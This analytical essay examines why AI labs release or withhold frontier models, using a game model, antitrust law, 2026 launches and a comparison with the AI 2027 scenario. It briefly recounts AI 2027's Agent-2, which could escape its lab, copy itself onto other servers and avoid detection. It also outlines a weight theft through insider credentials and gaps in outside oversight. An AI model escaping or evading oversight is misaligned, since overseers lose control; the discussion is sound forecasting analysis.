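Labs release models repeatedly, so each can respond to what the other did last time. Suppose *g* is 1 and both labs hold, earning 7 each per round. Each plans to keep holding until the other releases, then to release every model from the next round onwards. A lab that releases first earns 8 instead of 7 in that round, but 5 instead of 7 in every later one. If it values each round at a fraction *w* of the round before, it gains nothing by releasing first as long as *w* is at least one third. Without any research value, *w* would have to be at least two thirds.

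Those conditions look easy to meet when rounds last only a few months. But a lab that expects its next model to decide the race will care little about later rounds. Its *w* will be close to zero, so the threat of future competition won't restrain it. The pattern is also harder to sustain among five labs than between two, because any one lab can break it.

Labs see a rival's release immediately, but they see little of how it uses its models internally. When a lab has released nothing for months, its rivals can't tell whether it has a finished model that it could launch soon, is still testing one, or has nothing ready. This matters most when *g* is between 2 and 3, because each lab then has to guess what the other will do.

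Promises are also harder to enforce when labs can break them secretly. Rivals would quickly notice if a lab released a model it had promised to withhold, but they might take a long time to notice if it used a model for research after promising not to. Suppose a secret breach, like an open one, earns a lab 8 a round instead of the 7 it gets for keeping the promise, and its rival takes four rounds to find out. Keeping the promise is then worthwhile only if the lab values each round at least 0.76 times as much as the one before, compared with one third if the rival finds out after one round.

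Knowing more about rivals can also make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended and does not cause a disaster.

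Suppose two teams have capabilities between 0 and 2, and each considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give a zero risk of disaster if neither team knows how capable it is, because cutting safety would then add more risk than it was worth. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both know both, because a team that knows it is only just ahead will take risks to stay there. More teams can also increase the risk, which is 60% for five teams that know nothing about their capabilities.

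The teams in this model choose how carefully to build an AI, not whether to release it. The first team to finish wins, even if it never sells anything. But releasing an AI would let rivals test it and see how close they are, which would give them much of the information that Armstrong and colleagues found dangerous. Keeping the AI internal would hide some of this information, but Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can also undermine trust and make it harder for teams to reach agreements.

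### Agreements to hold back

When *g* is below 2, both labs would earn more if they agreed to hold, but their customers would pay higher prices for older models. Competition law exists partly to prevent agreements like this.

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but ordinarily treat agreements to limit output as illegal per se, without considering the reasons for them. A court could treat a joint pause in developing and releasing models as an agreement to limit output.

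Even a court that did consider the reasons might reject safety as a defence. An American engineering association once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would mostly fall on people outside any transaction. But a lab that relied on this defence would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

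An agreement to withhold finished models while using them internally would probably be harder to defend than a pause in development, because customers would lose access to the new models while the labs kept the research benefits. The dangers inside the labs would also remain.

The legal risk also depends on how firmly the labs commit. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a lab would stop work on a model that failed a test for dangerous capabilities and notify the other labs, which would pause work on similar models until the labs had dealt with the danger. If each lab decided for itself whether to pause, there would be no agreement and little legal risk. A formal agreement would carry the most risk, and separate contracts with a shared auditor would fall in between.

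Terms such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties make a pause more likely to last, but they would also help a court establish that the labs had made an agreement. Without such terms, a lab could end up pausing alone, earning 2 + *g* while its rival earns 8. Anthropic acknowledged that a pause by one lab would mostly change which lab was ahead. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter calling on all labs to pause training for six months, but no lab did.

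Legal uncertainty may already limit cooperation between labs. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety, but only those that were already public. Lawfare suggested that the labs may have feared that sharing unreleased models would bring more scrutiny from regulators. The International Center for Law & Economics cited the same example in comments to American regulators and noted that Anthropic had asked for clearer rules on safety cooperation.

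Labs do cooperate when it doesn't require them to give up sales. For example, they share information about distillation, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports. Each company benefits from this information and can keep releasing models as before.

By September 2026, the heads of the two leading independent labs, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, agreed that AI development needed to slow (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). Amodei proposed that labs first admit embedded evaluators, then coordinate within democratic countries on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. He wrote that some of this coordination would be legally difficult and would need government support.

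Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). This was the easiest step to match, since a lab can admit evaluators without giving up any sales. Amodei wanted a waiver from American antitrust law for the next step, but Constantin points out that nobody in Europe could grant one. The EU has a similar ban in Article 101 of its founding treaty, although *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (2021) notes that the article also contains an exemption.

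Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The two-lab game gives some reason for suspicion, since the labs earn more if both hold back their models, even when *g* is zero and safety plays no part. But labs that sincerely wanted to slow down would need the same exemption. Limiting internal use as well as sales would make their request more credible, because the labs would then give up *g* too.

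Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution, though an unlikely one in the near term. If a law required labs to stop at certain capability thresholds, they could all stop without conspiring with each other. In the two-lab game, a large enough penalty for releasing would also make both labs hold. With *g* at 1, a lab gains 2 by releasing if its rival releases and 1 if its rival holds, so the penalty would have to be more than 2. At the scale of the example, that would be more than $2 billion a year, far above the fines in California and New York.

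### Rival launches in 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot released several strong models close together in autumn 2026, which allows a rough test of the game.

| Date | Lab | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| **September 1** | Anthropic | Released Claude Fable 5.1 |
| **September 3** | OpenAI | Announced GPT-6 Astra |
| **November 4** | Moonshot AI | Published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| **November 9** | Anthropic | Released Claude Fable 5.2 |
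| **November 17** | OpenAI | Released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |
| **November 30** | Anthropic | Announced a pause in general releases |

Both American labs presented their models as better than the competition. In *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra*, Kanchwala reports OpenAI's claim that Astra beat Fable 5.1 on several benchmarks. In November, OpenAI said GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2, then eight days old, on a test of professional work at 5% of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

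OpenAI can't have developed GPT-6.2 in the eight days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2, so Anthropic's release could only have affected GPT-6.2's launch date and price. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* emphasises better results at lower cost, but that isn't evidence that OpenAI chose the date in response to Anthropic.

The dates could also be a coincidence. Anthropic's last three Fable releases came 84 and 69 days apart, and OpenAI's two Astra models came 75 days apart. If OpenAI released a model every 75 days regardless of what Anthropic did, there would be about an 11% chance of an OpenAI release within eight days after any given Anthropic release. Two labs with similar schedules that launch close together once are also likely to do so again. OpenAI had released another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, before November, which gave it more chances to launch close to a rival's release.

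An earlier pair of launches is much less likely to have been a coincidence. On February 5, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, within minutes of each other according to the Oxford e-Research Centre (2026). OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude* describes OpenAI's announcement as timed to match Anthropic's. If so, OpenAI had a finished model ready and chose when to release it, which suggests it delayed the release by days or weeks rather than hoarding the model.

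The November prices are consistent with the assumption that labs earn less when both release. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) gives a price of $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, which was 20% below both the price of GPT-6 Astra and the June launch price of Anthropic's Fable 5. But the new model may also have been cheaper to run, in which case OpenAI could have cut its price without giving up profit.

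If the game is roughly right, the releases suggest that *g* was below 3 for both American labs, since above 3 they would have kept their models internal whatever their rivals did. The releases can't show whether *g* was below 2 or between 2 and 3, because labs in the higher range also release if they expect their rivals to, and Moonshot was publishing strong models anyway.

Anthropic's pause on November 30 doesn't fit a game about sales and research alone. OpenAI had released a new model less than two weeks before, so in that game Anthropic would have held only if its *g* had risen above 3. But Anthropic said it paused because its filters against misuse were not good enough, and the expected loss from misuse is a part of *L* that the game leaves out. Adding it would have the same effect as raising *g*, because a lab avoids the loss by holding. If the loss is 2 and *g* is 1.5, the lab should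 hold even if every rival releases.

The pause could eventually help show how large *g* is for OpenAI. If OpenAI kept releasing its strongest models while Google, Moonshot and every other serious rival also kept theirs internal, its *g* would have to be below 2. As long as any of them keeps releasing, OpenAI's own releases may only be a response to competition.

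## The AI 2027 scenario compared with events

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how a leading AI lab might reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. It calls the lab OpenBrain, a fictional company, to avoid singling out a real one. OpenBrain competes with other American labs, which are three to nine months behind it, and with a fictional Chinese lab, DeepCent. The story has two endings, one in which a misaligned AI kills everyone and one in which the labs slow down and keep control. OpenBrain makes the release decisions described below before the endings diverge.

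The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, published a forecast called *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, OpenAI later hired him, and in 2024 he broke with the company and founded the AI Futures Project to write a sequel. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who turned the team's material into a story.

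AI 2027 draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Its authors wrote it one period at a time, asking what would happen next. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. If the events happened a year or two late, that would be stronger evidence against the scenario's dates than against its account of how a leading lab behaves.

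### OpenBrain's release decisions

The table shows what OpenBrain does with each model, and its research multiplier at the time.

| Date in the story | Model | OpenBrain's decision | Research multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early 2026** | Agent-1 | Releases it | 1.5 |
| **Late 2026** | Agent-1-mini | Releases it | About 2 |
| **January 2027** | Agent-2 | Keeps it internal | 3 |
| **March 2027** | Agent-3 | Keeps it internal | 4 |
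| **June 2027** | Improved Agent-3 | Keeps it internal | 10 |
| **July 2027** | Agent-3-mini | Releases it | 10 to 25 |

OpenBrain finishes Agent-1 in late 2025 and uses it for AI research while still selling an older model, Agent-0. By early 2026, several competitors have released models as good as Agent-0, one of them open-weight, and OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1. Late in the year, as others seem to be catching up again, it releases Agent-1-mini, which costs a tenth as much. Like the leader in the earlier leader-and-follower example, OpenBrain so far holds its best model until a follower threatens its sales. AI 2027 says in a footnote that its authors expect a real lab to release models more often, and that they left out the smaller releases for brevity.

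In AI 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds in January 2027 that Agent-2 might be able to escape from the company, copy itself onto other servers and avoid detection. OpenBrain cites these dangers when it decides not to release the model, but AI 2027 puts the words "dangers" and "responsibly" in quotation marks when it describes the decision, and adds that the company wants to focus on its own AI research. A footnote gives two other, more ordinary reasons. Agent-2 is still improving quickly with further training, so there is no particular reason to turn it into a product yet, and labs often take a few months to release a model anyway, partly because they have to test its safety.

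By May in the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain has no near-term plans to release Agent-2 or Agent-3. Its safety team puts less effort into the usual defences against misuse because it expects Agent-3 to stay internal for the foreseeable future. This looks more like hoarding than a delayed release.

In July, the trailing American labs release models close to the automated coder that OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain responds by announcing that it has achieved AGI and releasing Agent-3-mini, a distilled version of Agent-3 that is less capable but ten times cheaper. Agent-3-mini is still better than the other labs' models, so OpenBrain wins customers without selling its best model.

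OpenBrain gives Agent-3-mini to outside evaluators only a week before the release. One of them trains it further on data about biological weapons and finds that it could be frighteningly good at helping amateurs build them. OpenBrain sells access anyway, relying on the model's strong resistance to jailbreaks and on keeping the weights on its own servers. In January, when competitors were far behind, OpenBrain had treated danger as a reason to withhold Agent-2, but by July competitors had products to sell. While withholding Agent-2, OpenBrain also ran thousands of copies of it for research, which a lab that mainly feared the model would have limited.

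### How a few months become a large gap

OpenBrain's research multipliers already account for the time its experiments take to run. Agent-3 arrives in March, and OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini four months later, in July. If the multiplier is 4 from March through May and 10 in June, OpenBrain makes 22 months of ordinary algorithmic progress in those four months.

The four-month wait in AI 2027 is not unusual, since OpenAI kept GPT-4 internal for six months. But OpenBrain, the lab in the scenario, makes much more progress during its wait. By July, when customers receive a distilled version of Agent-3, OpenBrain has been improving the original model at up to ten times the old speed.

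AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to algorithms and half to compute. Because compute still grows at its normal rate, the scenario estimates that overall progress is only about five times as fast when algorithms improve ten times as fast. The need to run experiments also limits the gains. In March, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders, each working at 30 times normal speed, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast as usual.

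By June in the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain uses 6% of its compute to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and 25% for experiments. The rest goes to training, producing training data and serving customers. The small share for running copies fits the earlier estimate that OpenAI's researchers need little compute to run models compared with what they need for experiments.

These shares of compute help explain why OpenBrain sells a smaller model. AI 2027 says that OpenBrain designed Agent-3-mini to use little compute so that serving customers would not hold up its internal work. Suppose customers' use of Agent-3-mini takes 5% of OpenBrain's compute. If the full Agent-3 needs ten times as much compute for the same work, it would take 50%, more than the experiments and the internal copies together. OpenBrain could charge more for the full model and serve fewer customers, but in July it wants to win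 customers back from competitors quickly.

### Theft and outside oversight

In AI 2027, OpenBrain tells only a small group what Agent-2 can do, including 200 of its own staff and 50 government officials. Chinese intelligence has spies in that group and steals the model in February 2027. AI 2027 describes an attacker who uses an insider's credentials to copy the model in pieces from about 25 servers in under two hours.

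Keeping Agent-2 internal therefore fails to protect it from DeepCent, though it still keeps the model from customers and other American labs. OpenBrain still keeps its lead. It has twice as much compute as DeepCent and produces Agent-3 a month after the theft. By August, DeepCent is two months behind, with a multiplier of 10 to OpenBrain's 25. In the earlier two-period example, theft wiped out the leader's advantage because the leader had nothing better to sell next. A leader that improves quickly enough can recover from a theft, as long as the thief has too few chips to make full use of the stolen model.

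Real labs may be less secure than OpenBrain. In the scenario, OpenBrain can defend its weights against criminal hacking groups and disgruntled employees by mid-2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a review by Kokotajlo, Lifland and a colleague, judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached that level, partly because they were not yet secure against AI agents. It added that the labs might do better if judged only on the security of their model files.

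OpenBrain also avoids scrutiny from abroad. It had agreed to share models with the UK's AI Security Institute before deployment, but the agreement counts only external deployment, so the institute learns nothing about Agent-2 or Agent-3. European officials' knowledge is also out of date, because OpenBrain has not deployed its best models in the EU. Both Pistillo and Stix et al. found the same gap in real legal texts.

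Since AI 2027 came out, California has made such secrecy harder by passing SB 53. The law would require OpenBrain, whose staff work in San Francisco, to report catastrophic risks from internal use every three months. But OpenBrain takes only two months to go from Agent-2 to Agent-3, so it could do this between reports.

### Whether the story's assumptions held

OpenBrain can withhold Agent-2 because it has a lead of several months, large gains from internal use, enough money, and a government that lets it continue. If it lacked any one of these, withholding the model would be much harder or less useful.

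The scenario's prediction about the leading lab's lead has held up worst. In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the actual lead among the top American labs at zero to two months, compared with three to nine in the scenario. One reader commented that it no longer made sense to speak of a leader, since different companies were ahead in different areas. The shorter a lab's lead, the sooner it loses sales by keeping a model internal.

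Later events also suggest that leads are short. Logan Graham, head of the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, estimated in April 2026 that competitors could match Mythos Preview's hacking skills in six to eighteen months, according to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026). Four months after Anthropic announced the model, OpenAI found early evidence of critical hacking abilities in Astra. The two companies may not have measured the same thing, and either could have a longer lead among its unreleased models than outsiders can see. But OpenBrain also leads in the models it sells, whereas in autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI matched or overtook each other's public models within months.

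The gains from internal use look much closer to the forecast. The authors estimate that a multiplier of 4, which OpenBrain reaches in March 2027, makes overall progress about twice as fast. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace in October 2026. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Finds "AI 2027" Forecast Broadly on Track for Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo considered this roughly five months ahead of schedule, which fits the March date. By the earlier calculation, a multiplier of 3 would be enough to double the pace. OpenBrain reaches that in January, so Anthropic would be only three months ahead. Because METR's range of estimates is wide and Anthropic redacted some information, the lead could be much smaller, or there could be none.

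Real labs earn more than *AI 2027* predicted. In the scenario, OpenBrain has revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and spends $40 billion on compute, so it needs outside money even while it releases its best models. Anthropic took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of the year, and its total will be about $50 billion if it earns as much in the fourth quarter as in the third. OpenBrain's annualised revenue (monthly revenue times twelve) reaches $55 billion by the end of the year. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's above $65 billion in August.

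Anthropic also spent less on compute than OpenBrain, at a rate of about $24 billion a year in the first half of 2026, so it can withhold a model for longer without running out of money. But if withholding a model reduced a lab's revenue by 20%, Anthropic would lose about $10 billion a year, compared with $7 billion for OpenBrain. OpenAI, whose losses exceed its revenue, is in a weaker position than OpenBrain.

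The American government has been less friendly to a leading lab than it is in the scenario. There, the President supports OpenBrain, the leading lab, and trailing labs fail to get regulation that would slow it down. FutureSearch reports that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a $200 million contract in July 2025 but designated it a "supply chain risk" in February 2026, after the company refused some of the Pentagon's demands. A federal judge blocked the designation. In June 2026, another government order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 for nearly three weeks.

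In both disputes, the government objected to how Anthropic supplied its models to others. It has asked for little more on internal use than the voluntary promises in the White House Accord. OpenBrain has similar freedom in the AI 2027 scenario. Labs have a further reason to keep models internal when the government is stricter about release than about internal use.

### How long real labs have kept models internal

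The table gives cases in which outsiders can roughly date both internal use and general release.

| Model | In internal use | General release | Known gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4** | From 2022 | March 2023 | 6 months |
| **Claude Mythos Preview** | From February 24, 2026 | June 9, 2026, as Fable 5, a model of the same class | 15 weeks |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | By July 2026 | September 2026 | At least a month |

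Customers waited longest for GPT-4, even though OpenAI had much less help from AI at the time. The wait has therefore not grown steadily as models became more useful for research. It may have been shorter in early 2026. A reader of the AI Futures Project's February review estimated that customers received the best coding models only about a month after the labs' own staff, but said this was speculation.

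AI labs have several times reported mathematics results from models that outsiders could not use. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal, at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. An experimental OpenAI model got the same score. Google released a faster, weaker version of Deep Think to its highest-paying subscribers less than two weeks after announcing the result, and gave the gold-medal version to a small group of mathematicians. OpenAI said it would not release a model with that level of mathematical ability for many months.

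The two companies had reached the same level of ability but made different choices about release. However, Google's olympiad version took hours to solve a problem, so few subscribers would have found it practical. Google sold a cheaper version of an expensive model, as OpenBrain does with Agent-3-mini, but unlike OpenBrain it did not wait for a competitor to launch first.

A year later, several AI systems got perfect scores at the 2026 olympiad, and *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that AI agents had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions within a couple of months. Unreleased models produced some of the year's best-known results. Virginia Vassilevska Williams wrote in an October 2026 note that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof behind *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which refuted two long-standing assumptions about how quickly computers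 can solve certain problems. According to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026), an internal model also found the counterexample that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces.

A proof shows that a lab had a strong model by a certain date, but not how long the lab had been using the model or when customers will get it. The October proof appeared five weeks before Anthropic released Fable 5.2. The model that produced it may have been an early version of Fable 5.2, in which case customers waited at least five weeks for it, or a stronger model that they still did not have in December. The mathematical results are also a poor measure of how much labs keep internal, because a lab may run a model on a famous problem for far longer than any customer would pay for.

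A better measure comes from METR's study of Anthropic, which plotted the abilities of internal and public models over time. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used the chart to compare them day by day from late February to late September 2026. Anthropic's best internal model was ahead by an average of about 5 points on a capability index, or 5.4 points counting the weeks when Fable 5 was unavailable.

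The AI Futures Project estimated in mid-2026 that the leading models were gaining about 15 points a year on a similar index. At that rate, 5 points correspond to four months of progress, or two months if Anthropic was gaining 30 points a year. The true gap may be larger, because METR dated each internal model from when most employees could use it, and a smaller team may have had it earlier.

AI 2027 also describes a gap opening between OpenBrain's internal and public models in early 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected outsiders to understand the frontier less and less, since the models would be best at AI research, which they could rarely observe. OpenBrain makes this worse by treating dangerous research ability as a reason not to inform the public. But safety researchers had warned about that ability because they feared that fast internal progress would make it harder for people to keep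 up.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposed that no lab should use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. Brinton would restrict labs' internal research to publicly released models, and argues that this would not badly damage their revenue. Under either rule, OpenBrain could not have used the unreleased Agent-2 to build Agent-3, and it would have lost its main reason to keep Agent-2 internal.

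Suppose a lab finishes a stronger model every 120 days. Under Patel's rule, if it releases each model immediately, it can use that model for research after 90 days, in time for the last 30 days of work on the next one. If it needs 45 days to prepare a release, it can use the model only after 135 days, when the next one is already finished. The lab would therefore be under pressure to shorten its safety testing. Withholding a model like Mythos Preview from the public would keep criminals from misusing it, but the lab would also have to give up the model's help with research.

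### The authors' reviews and their critics

The AI 2027 team has reviewed its forecast repeatedly. Its February 2026 review compared 15 numerical predictions with events and concluded that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Scores on one coding test had reached 74.5% by mid-2025, below the predicted 85%, while OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. The overall estimate depends on how the predictions are combined. A simple average of all 15, seven of which concerned compute, gives 75%.

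By their mid-2026 review, the authors put progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. They attributed part of the shortfall to a change in their own estimates. They now think AI helped researchers less in early 2025 than they had assumed, so progress since then has started from a lower level. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median date for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028.

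Outsiders have reached broadly similar results, which makes it less likely that the authors graded themselves too generously. In April, *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, 4 as behind, and the other 22 as still emerging or not yet testable. Such counts are weak evidence about the forecast's central claims because they weight easy and hard predictions equally. The authors admit, for example, that their description of how labs train models was already true when they published it.

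FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed to the original timeline forecast, but its own prediction was more cautious than the scenario's. It expected research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention to delay superhuman coders until 2032. In April 2026, it changed that date to 2031, only a year earlier, but found the parallels between the scenario and events unnerving. It compared Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview with OpenBrain's decision about Agent-2, and thought it more likely than before that "frontier labs will increasingly not release their best models".

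Mythos Preview resembles Agent-2 more closely in its abilities than in how its developer handled it. Agent-1 becomes a good hacker because OpenBrain trained it to write code, and Anthropic explained Mythos Preview's hacking skills in the same way. But OpenBrain tells only a small group what Agent-2 can do, while Anthropic published what Mythos Preview could do and gave competing companies access to it. Anthropic also sold a similar model nine weeks later, whereas OpenBrain releases nothing comparable for six months.

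MIT Technology Review checked the forecast itself in December 2026. According to Newsroom America, it found the forecast largely right about labs' revenue, power use, data-centre spending, hacking and coding, but much weaker on how society would respond. Neither the predicted 30% rise in the American stock market nor the predicted 10,000-person protest against AI in Washington had happened. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, said the predictions about models had been good but those about their social and economic impact had been wrong.

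That criticism matters for release decisions because *AI 2027* predicts that customers will adopt new models quickly. If companies take years to reorganise their work around AI, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, a lab earns less from each new release in the short run and so loses less by holding a model back for a few months. But labs' revenue has grown faster than Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted, which suggests that customers value new models even if their productivity has not yet visibly improved.

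Other critics reject the forecast as a whole. The linguist Emily Bender called it "Big Tech fan fiction", and the AI researcher Gary Marcus described it as "a work of fiction, not a work of science". Its narrative form makes it more persuasive than a table of probabilities would be, and readers can easily forget that a long chain of likely events is itself unlikely. Still, AI 2027 gives dates and numbers that others can check, and many of those for 2026 have turned out roughly right.

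A more specific objection is that the scenario is credible up to the end of 2026 but not afterwards, when Agent-2 triples the speed of research and people become less and less necessary. "AI 2027" partly agrees. Its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 mostly extended existing trends, while those for 2027 depend on AI speeding up its own development. It says the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. The Forecasting Research Institute gave a 26% chance that automated research would bring a "fast year" for frontier AI by the end of 2027.

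If the sceptics are right about the jump, OpenBrain would have much less reason to keep Agent-2 internal. A model that only doubles the speed of research is still valuable, but Agent-1 already did that, and OpenBrain sold it.

### Matches, misses and predictions not yet due

| Prediction | Situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| **A gap opens between the leader's internal and public models** | Matches |
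| **Models become strong hackers by learning to code** | Matches, and arrived early |
| **The leading Chinese lab is about six months behind** | Roughly matches |
| **The leader earns $35 billion in 2026** | Anthropic will exceed it |
| **The leader is three to nine months ahead of American rivals** | Does not match |
| **China merges its companies' AI research** | Does not match |
| **The leader withholds its best model to focus on research** | Not due until January 2027 |
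| **China steals that model** | Not due until February 2027 |
| **The leader sells a smaller version after rivals launch** | Not due until July 2027 |

In AI 2027, OpenBrain is still releasing its strongest finished models at the end of 2026. Real labs sold strong models throughout that year, which fits the forecast but would also fit one in which labs never hold models back. Even an exact match up to December 2026 could not show that OpenBrain's later behaviour was realistic.

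Anthropic paused releases in November, two months before OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 in the scenario. However, Anthropic attributed the pause to inadequate misuse filters and said it would resume releases once they improved, whereas OpenBrain's team puts less effort into such defences. Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of one model. The pause would more closely resemble the scenario if Anthropic repaired its filters and still did not release the model, or if it used the model for research without restriction while customers waited.

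If progress runs at 70% to 90% of the forecast's pace, the decision about Agent-2 would fall between March and October 2027, and the release of Agent-3-mini between October 2027 and June 2028. Both could happen sooner if METR is right that Anthropic has recently accelerated. The dates could also pass without anyone outside the labs noticing. MIT Technology Review warned that if models become more valuable as internal tools than as products, companies may stop releasing the best ones, and outsiders may be unable to check the forecast again.
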